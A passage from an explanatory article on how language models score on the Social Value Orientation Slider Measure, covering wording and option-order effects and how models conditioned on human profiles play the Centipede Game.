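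Prompted players may also differ from each other more than people do. Slumbers and colleagues had no data on people's orientations in this game, so they checked the method with four cultural types from an earlier study of human players. Players described in the prompt as community-minded spent about twice as much on the settlement's health as those described as individualistic, whereas the four types of human players had spent about the same.

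### The Slider Measure on language models

Other researchers have given language models the Slider Measure itself, an early example being *Heterogeneous Value Alignment Evaluation for Large Language Models* (2023). According to *Large Language Model Psychometrics* (2025), a review of psychological tests on these systems, the results are mostly prosocial. A preference for equal splits could explain this, since the Slider Measure counts those who seek equality as prosocial. Cook, Modig and colleagues (2025) found that most models favour equal splits when they divide money, and estimated that the models are more averse to inequality than people usually are. The models' choices shifted when the researchers changed the wording, for example by hiding the social context.

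It is not obvious what a language model's score measures. In a paid Slider task, a person who chooses 85 each over 100 for themselves and 50 for the other person earns less money. A language model that makes the same choice gives up nothing, because it never receives the points. Its score therefore cannot be the rate at which it trades its own gains for someone else's. The score could still describe a tendency in the model's answers. That tendency would be worth knowing if it stayed the same when the wording changed and predicted what the model does in other tasks. The Slider has to meet the same two requirements when used with people.

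In *Conditioning LLMs on Social Value Orientation improves behavioural alignment*, Saponara, Abels and colleagues (2026) tested eight models with step-by-step reasoning switched off. They asked each model either to choose as a participant or to predict what a participant would choose, and listed the options in normal or reverse order. Predictions tended to give higher social value orientation scores. One model, GPT-5.4, went from self-interested to prosocial when predicting. Reversing the options lowered scores on average, although the amounts were the same.

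A preference for the first option listed could produce this effect. A program that always picked the first option, without weighing anyone's gains, would score 30.5 with the options in the usual order and count as prosocial. With the order reversed, it would score 14.7 and count as an individualist.

The models' scores also had no detectable link with how they played the Centipede Game, though with only eight models even a fairly strong link could go unnoticed. In this game, two players take turns choosing whether to pass or to end the game by taking three quarters of a pot and leaving the rest to the other player. The pot starts at 40 points and grows by 40 each turn. If both players pass every time, the game ends after six turns, and they get nothing in one version and equal shares in the other.

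Describing an orientation to the models worked better than measuring one. Saponara and colleagues gave each model a real participant's six Slider answers, along with the score and category, and told it to act accordingly. They repeated this for 56 sets of answers, weighting each by how common it was among people. Higher scores generally made the models less likely to take the pot, but made them slightly more likely to take it on the last turn of the version that can end with nothing. Taking on that turn leaves 180 points for one player and 60 for the other, so concern for the other player is an added reason to take.

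The models' choices also came closer to those of 326 human players, with the average error falling by 25% in one version and 36% in the other. The models were told to act on the profile, so this shows that they can work out what an orientation implies in a new game, but it doesn't show that they have one themselves. *Understanding the Mechanism of Altruism in Large Language Models* (2026) reports a similar response to instructions, with a model giving away 49.1% of its money when the prompt described a generous person and 22.1% when it described a selfish one. Even with human profiles, the models often imitated people poorly in the Centipede Game. In the version that can end with nothing, an agent that tossed a coin every turn came closer to human play than six of the eight models did.
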